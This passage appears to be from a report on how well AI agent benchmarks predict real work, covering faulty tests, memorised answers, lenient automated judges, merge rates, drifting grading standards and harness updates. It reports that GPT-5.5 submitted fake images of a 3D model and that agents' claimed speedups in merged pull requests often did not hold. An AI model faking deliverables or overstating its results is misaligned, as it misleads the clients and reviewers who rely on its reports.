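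The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test runs. Other tests check for work that the task doesn't request. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, and the SWE-bench task based on it describes only one but tests all three.

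In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier made a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They based it on 40 of the tasks that five leading systems had all failed, 14 of which they found invalid. OpenAI's review covered more tasks and used more reviewers, so its figure deserves more weight.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. Some prompts leave out requirements that are tested, and others point to the wrong behaviour.

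The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than it should be. According to OpenAI's two counts, 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, and another 4% to 9% are flawed mainly because their tests check too little. A model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score about 75% to 77%. To reach 80.3%, the top model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose prompts were incomplete or misleading.

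A model that passes tests requiring details the issue doesn't mention may have guessed those details or remembered them from training. OpenAI found direct evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the Django version that had introduced it. Near the top of such a benchmark, a model may score a few points higher only because it has seen more of the answers.

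#### How this fits with METR's result

METR found hardly any wrongly rejected patches, which at first sight seems to contradict OpenAI's audits. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one issue.

Both findings can be true. A task with an unfair test can still receive a bad patch, and METR's patches came partly from older models that wrote many bad ones. The standards also differ, since OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests would reject working code, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches as well. Scores therefore understate how often models write working code, because faulty tests reject some of it, and overstate how often they write code that maintainers would merge, because the code isn't reviewed. The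 size of each error depends on the model, so no fixed correction can account for both.

### Levels go out of date quickly

The Remote Labor Index shows that a low score on realistic work predicts little about the following year. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

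The best rate on the index was 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (roughly, "The big ranking of AI workers", 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models were not the only cause of the rise. The July tests used a new harness in which a second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. A buyer can use the same harness and budget, so the higher rate is still real. (US export controls interrupted the July test after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.)

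Test builders have also started to grade more strictly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses METR's criterion of whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. If the graders judge as maintainers would, the score needs no correction for changes that pass tests but wouldn't be merged. But it doesn't measure how much models have improved since METR's study, because the tasks are different.

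Benchmarks with similar descriptions can produce very different scores, even when they appear within weeks of each other. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), agents work through a nine-hour day in 56 simulated companies, with 15 colleagues, a handbook and events that interrupt their plans. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days. SWE-CoWork, which appeared less than three weeks earlier, also uses simulated colleagues and an all-or-nothing rule, but its best result was 8%.

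ORGWorld's office routines and SWE-CoWork's 3,000-line software projects are different jobs, and SWE-CoWork's published results don't include Fable 5.2. Results also depend on which models are tested, since 13 of ORGWorld's 18 models solved fewer than 20% of the days. A company therefore has no typical production score to compare with a typical score on curated benchmarks.

### Do rankings agree when levels differ?

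A benchmark whose scores are too high or too low can still help in choosing a model if it ranks the models correctly. The Remote Labor Index offers a direct test of this, because the Center for AI Safety also had an automated judge grade the deliverables. 新智元 reports that the judge ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half.

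Human reviewers gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 8.3% and GPT-5.5 a rate of 6.3%. The automated judge would therefore have given them roughly 21% and 19%. Opus 4.8 would still lead, but by a smaller ratio. Both estimates are higher than the 16.1% that human reviewers gave Fable 5, so a table that mixed Fable 5's human grade with the other models' automated grades would rank Fable 5 last, even though human reviewers rated it highest.

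The judge is lenient partly because checking a deliverable can be as hard as making it. In a 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, and a reviewer could notice this only by opening the 3D model.

METR's study gives less reason to trust benchmark rankings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 performed almost equally under automated grading, passing the tests on 61 and 60 of the 95 tasks. But when METR excludes GPT-5, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate falls from 24.2 to 20.6 percentage points, which implies that GPT-5's own gap was about 39 points. That puts its adjusted acceptance rate at about 26%, compared with an average of 33% for the four Claude models, even though it passed the tests on more tasks than they did on average.

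This difference is probably too large to be chance, and it fits METR's observation that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models. Four maintainers can't represent every project, and GPT-5 is long out of date. But the case shows that if a grader ignores something on which the models differ, such as code quality, its ranking is unreliable for buyers who care about that quality.

Like reliability, agreement between rankings depends on which models are compared. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are well ahead of the rest under both counting methods, but which of the two comes first depends on the method, with a margin of one assignment. A company choosing between the top three models should therefore calculate the agreement for strong models only.

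The way builders select tasks can also change how models rank. If they keep only tasks that one model failed, that model is at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses. A fair selection would use several models from different companies, or no models at all.

Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index of model capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

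### What data from real use can validate

A company that already uses agents can measure how often they succeed at their actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", does this for the company's researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

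| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work, which a single benchmark score could not have predicted. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

These figures are good evidence of how agents do on the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. They don't show how agents would do on all research work, because the researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate understates progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they stop delegating tasks at which agents fail. The success rates and the hours are also estimates.

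#### A 33-fold gap?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He compares models' 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's.

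The ratio sounds larger than the difference in success rates. In OpenAI's October data, success falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks become twice as long. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) therefore drop from 0.85 to 0.54, or 37% per doubling. A horizon 33 times as long is about five doublings. If the odds keep changing at this rate, they would be about ten times as high, which would raise success on the two-to-four-hour tasks from 46% to about 90%.

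A gap between 46% and 90% would still be large, but the comparison is between different tasks with different graders, and the benchmark horizons are themselves extrapolations. Naam's data are a good reason not to use benchmark horizons as forecasts for a particular workplace, though the data don't establish how much of the gap comes from the messiness of real work.

#### Does a merge prove that the work is good?

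A merged pull request is work that a real project has accepted, so the merge rate is one measure of how well coding agents do in real use. Gorinova and colleagues cite data on 456,000 pull requests by agents, of which projects accepted between 35% and 64%, and contrast this with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence of a gap between benchmark results and real use, because the pull requests come from different tasks than the benchmark and often from different models. Projects may also reject good code because they don't want the feature.

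They also accept code that doesn't do what the agent claims. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents claimed to have made software faster or more efficient, and re-ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

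Maintainers accepted 33% of these changes in projects where they had merged few of the agents' other pull requests, and 84% in projects where they had merged many. The kind of fix, its description and its tests made no detectable difference. The 30 changes are a small sample, and speed is unusually hard to judge by reading code. Still, a merge shows only that a maintainer was satisfied, so benchmark builders who use past merges as reference answers should measure any claimed speedup before relying on it.

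#### People and agents together

Most benchmarks test the agent working alone, but many users intervene while it works. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they knew. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and those who worked through an issue step by step succeeded more often than those who asked the agent for everything at once.

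This supports METR's caution about agents that get only one attempt. However, the developers chose how to work, and those who went step by step may have been more skilled or had easier issues. The study is also from June 2025, and today's agents need less guidance.

#### More code, but how much more software?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is evidence that the extra code was not obviously worse. But developers who have to produce twice as many pull requests can split their work into smaller ones, and a company usually reverses a change only when someone notices a serious problem. The study can't validate a benchmark's success rate, because a pull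 request may contain any mixture of human and AI work.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. The 30% may understate the gain, because a release can also contain more than it used to.

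These numbers can't validate or refute a benchmark either. An agent could resolve 90% of its tasks, exactly as a benchmark predicted, while the company released little more software because its reviewers were overloaded. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly warned that it expected overall research progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments.

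To validate its benchmark, a company needs to compare benchmark scores with results in real use. For every agent version it releases, it can record the score, how much of the version's work staff accept, and how long they spend correcting it. If versions with higher scores need at least as much correction on similar jobs, the benchmark is testing the wrong things. With only three or four versions, though, chance could easily produce or hide such a pattern.

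## Keeping the evaluation current as standards and products change

A company that records a score for every agent version may find after a year that it can't compare the scores. A lower score may mean that the agent got worse, but the experts may also have become stricter, or the tasks may have changed. The response depends on the cause:

| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' standard | An investor rejects reports that she would have accepted in spring | Regrade old outputs with the new rubric |
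| The business need | The company now writes its reports for lenders instead of investors | Write new tasks and run the old agent on them |
| The software environment | The compiler that a task needs no longer exists | Replace the task, and run one agent on both the old and the new set |
| The agent product | The harness updates itself overnight | Run both versions on the same tasks |

### When experts raise the bar

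Graders often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. As the participants graded outputs, they redefined some of their criteria and changed which ones they used, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Several went back to change earlier grades. One who had graded outputs before choosing criteria discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, and another thought everybody should have to look at 20 outputs first.

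That study was small, and each participant spent at most 40 minutes with the tool. AlphaEval suggests that standards also drift over months, and for other reasons. Lu and colleagues report that partners revised their standards because agents had improved and business priorities had shifted. They don't report which criteria changed or whether they regraded earlier runs. If they graded some of the 14 configurations before a change and others after it, comparing them would be unfair. They keep their graders and reference answers under version control, so they could check this.

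A team can reduce the early kind of drift by having its experts grade about 20 outputs before it fixes the rubric. It can't prevent the later kind and shouldn't try to, because a standard from last year may accept reports that clients no longer would. What it can do is keep the scores comparable:

1. Give every version of the rubric a number, and store that number with each score, along with the name and version of the LLM judge.
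2. Keep the files that each agent delivered as well as their scores.
3. When the experts change a criterion, write down what changed and why.
4. Regrade the stored outputs of at least the agent currently in use, with the new rubric and the same judge.
5. Compare only scores that come from the same version of the rubric.

In an invented example, an old agent scored 70 under the old rubric. The experts then tightened the rubric, and a new agent scored 68 under the new one.

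| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 62 |
| New agent | not graded | 68 |

Without the 62, the new agent appears to be 2 points worse. Regrading the old agent's outputs shows that the stricter rubric lowered the score by 8 points and that the new agent is 6 points better:

68 − 70 = (62 − 70) + (68 − 62) = −8 + 6

The 8 points are more certain than the 6, because they come from grading the same files twice and variation between the agent's runs can't explain them. The 6 points come from different runs, so the team needs repeated runs to rule out luck. The team can also grade the new agent's outputs under the old rubric. If the new agent is ahead under both rubrics, the choice of rubric doesn't affect the decision.

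Regrading is much cheaper than running the old agent again, but it is unfair if the new rubric contains a requirement that the old agent could not have discovered. If the company decides in June that every report must include a section on regulation, a report from March will fail that criterion however good the agent was. Because the business need has changed, the team should add the requirement to the request or the files and run the old agent again. If the old agent is no longer available, the team can leave the new criterion out of the comparison.

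Standards can also change without any edit to the rubric, for example if experts start to read "adequate market analysis" more strictly. To detect this, a team can mix ten old outputs into each grading session without telling the experts which they are. If the experts passed eight of them last year and pass four now, their standard has probably risen, but ten outputs are too few to reveal a small shift.

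### When the environment expires

REAP can't restore old versions of Meta's code, because compilers expire after 30 to 365 days and the search tools show only the current code. According to Jha and colleagues, the build system and type checker also rely on precomputed indexes of the whole codebase, which expire within days to weeks. An engineer could try to build a new index for the old code, but today's tools may not be compatible with it.

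Reversing single changes in today's code avoids these problems, but only for a while. Over time, fewer old changes reverse cleanly, so a fixed set of tasks would slowly shrink. Jha and colleagues therefore plan to rerun the pipeline periodically and replace stale tasks with recent ones. They don't give a schedule, but it would be sensible to rerun it when the number of usable tasks falls below some minimum, such as 100.

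Environments outside large companies also become outdated, though more slowly. AlphaEval runs in containers with fixed software versions, which should keep its circuit-board tasks usable for a long time. Its technology research tasks will age faster because they depend on web searches. One task is to write a report on AI startups in 2025, and an agent that attempts it in 2027 will find companies that have failed or been sold. The builders would have to update the reference facts or give the agent saved web pages.

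#### Fresh tasks and contamination

Collecting new tasks also helps prevent contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. A model can't have trained on a request that a developer typed after the model's training data ended. Contamination can inflate scores, as shown by OpenAI's evidence that GPT-5.2 had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified.

Jha and colleagues call the refreshed benchmark contamination-free, which is true only as long as nobody trains on its tasks. They also suggest that tasks like Harvest's could one day serve as rewards for training coding models. A company that uses them this way needs separate tasks for testing and should choose them before training begins.

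#### The cost to comparisons over time

After a refresh, it is difficult to tell whether this year's agent is better than last year's, because the new tasks may be easier or harder. Comparisons between two models on the same set of tasks aren't affected. Jha and colleagues consider the problem straightforward to handle if some tasks stay in the benchmark between refreshes.

Keeping the evaluation current is probably harder than has been suggested. The tasks that remain usable are those in parts of the code that nobody has changed, which may not be typical. They are also the oldest tasks, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If only 40 remain, each one is worth 2.5 percentage points of the score. Changes to the pipeline can also change the benchmark, as reordering REAP's steps did. A team should therefore give its pipeline a version number that also covers the model that classifies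 the requests.

A better way to link two sets of tasks is to run the same agent on both when the team refreshes the tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the current agent solves 58% of the old set and 52% of the new one. The new set is then about 6 points harder for that agent, and 52% is the score the next agent has to beat. This takes one extra round of runs, which the team has to do while the old tasks still work, so it can't wait until somebody asks for the comparison.

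### When the product changes

Harnesses change faster than most other software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Many coding agents install updates automatically or press users to install them, and when an agent then seems worse, users usually blame the model.

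To find out what the updates do, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness. They kept the model fixed by running an open-weight one, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server, so no provider could change it without their knowledge. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 runs.

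Across 35 releases, the share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. One of the earliest releases reached 39%. Success showed no statistically significant trend over time (the rank correlation between release order and success was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before), but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

Some of the variation in scores between releases was due to chance. The two runs of each release gave the same result on 87.7% of tasks, which implies that chance alone gives each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points. The actual span was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, but a difference of less than about 7 points between any two could easily be chance.

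The change in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, a rise of roughly 70%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to an opening prompt that grew by about 8% and an agent that took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so token use grows faster than the number of turns. But by a rough calculation, these two changes would raise token use by only 27% to 39%. Something else, perhaps longer output from the tools, probably contributed.

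Single updates could have a large effect. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results appear to the model. Both changes passed all of the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software works but not how well the agent does its job. (Elsewhere in the paper, the increase for this release is 139%, so the exact size is uncertain.)

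The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of work. Later releases may contain features that help newer models, or that users value but SWE-bench doesn't test, such as support for other languages. The time limit may also have held back the later releases, since they take more turns. The study is good evidence that a harness update can change an agent's cost considerably with the same model, but weaker evidence that two years of updates to other products brought no improvement.

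A company should therefore turn off automatic updates where it can and test each new version before staff get it. Both versions should attempt the same tasks with the same model, at least twice, and the team should record tokens as well as success. Fifty tasks will reveal a jump in cost or a serious fault, though not a loss of three points. If testing every release is too much work, changes to how the harness communicates with the model deserve priority, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that releases with large changes there tended to solve fewer tasks. (The correlation was weak, and weaker still after they allowed for the size of each release.)

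The provider of a hosted model may change it at the same time. As a safeguard, the team can run a control at every test, using an old version of the harness and an open-weight model on the company's own server. If the control's score moves by more than chance would explain, the tasks, the grader or the environment has changed. If the control's score stays steady while the hosted model's score falls in an unchanged harness, the provider has probably changed something. When the team refreshes the tasks, it can also run the control on both the old and new sets to help compare their scores.

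### Private or public tasks

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination and lets companies contribute work they would never publish, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. Reviewers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified only because they had access to them, whereas nobody outside Meta can look for similar faults in Harvest.

REAP, AlphaEval and ShellBench each release something different:

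| Benchmark | What outsiders get | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, built with REAP | The prompts for REAP's classifiers and the instructions for human labellers | Every task, test and score |
| AlphaEval | The evaluation framework, the construction method and a description of one task per domain | Any task that isn't public; Lu and colleagues don't say that they have released all 94 |
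| ShellBench | 20 of the 100 tasks, which the builders have designated for release, and the exact harness versions | The other 80 tasks, the user requests behind them and the final list of runs that counted |

Another company can use Meta's release to build its own benchmark in the same way, but the release doesn't help readers judge whether Harvest's 58% is right. ShellBench discloses the most about its tasks. For the restaurant task, Koc and colleagues print most of the material, including all nine criteria and the reference answer, so readers can decide whether it is fair to fail an agent for not naming its sources. But future models may train on the published answer.

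Readers can't check an evaluation's scores from the published tasks alone. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their December data don't include a final list of accepted runs, which would show which attempts they repeated or excluded because of technical faults. This matters because a team that repeats failed runs more readily than successful ones will raise its scores. Their archived records reproduce the success rates of 79 of the 94 configurations, but readers have to trust the published figures for the other 15.

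Whenever a company tests a hosted model, it sends its private tasks to the model's provider, so it should make sure that its contract forbids training on them.

For a company choosing an agent for its own staff, secrecy costs little, because its own experts can inspect every task and output. It costs much more when somebody uses a private benchmark to persuade others, particularly if that person sells one of the products in it. Builders in that position have several ways to earn trust without publishing everything:

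- They can publish a random sample of tasks, with complete outputs and grades, and report scores on the public and private tasks separately. If a new model improves much more on the public ones, it may have seen the answers.
- They can let an independent reviewer inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.
- They can publish tasks when they retire them. Meta's private code rules this out for Harvest, but a partner of AlphaEval might agree once its old criteria no longer give away anything valuable.
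- They can publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks and rubric before testing. This is a short code that would change if anyone edited the files, so a reviewer who later sees them can confirm that nobody adjusted the rubric after seeing the scores.

The random sample is the most useful of these for most readers because it lets them judge the tasks themselves. Twenty tasks are enough to reveal a common fault. If a quarter of a large benchmark's tasks were broken, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one.
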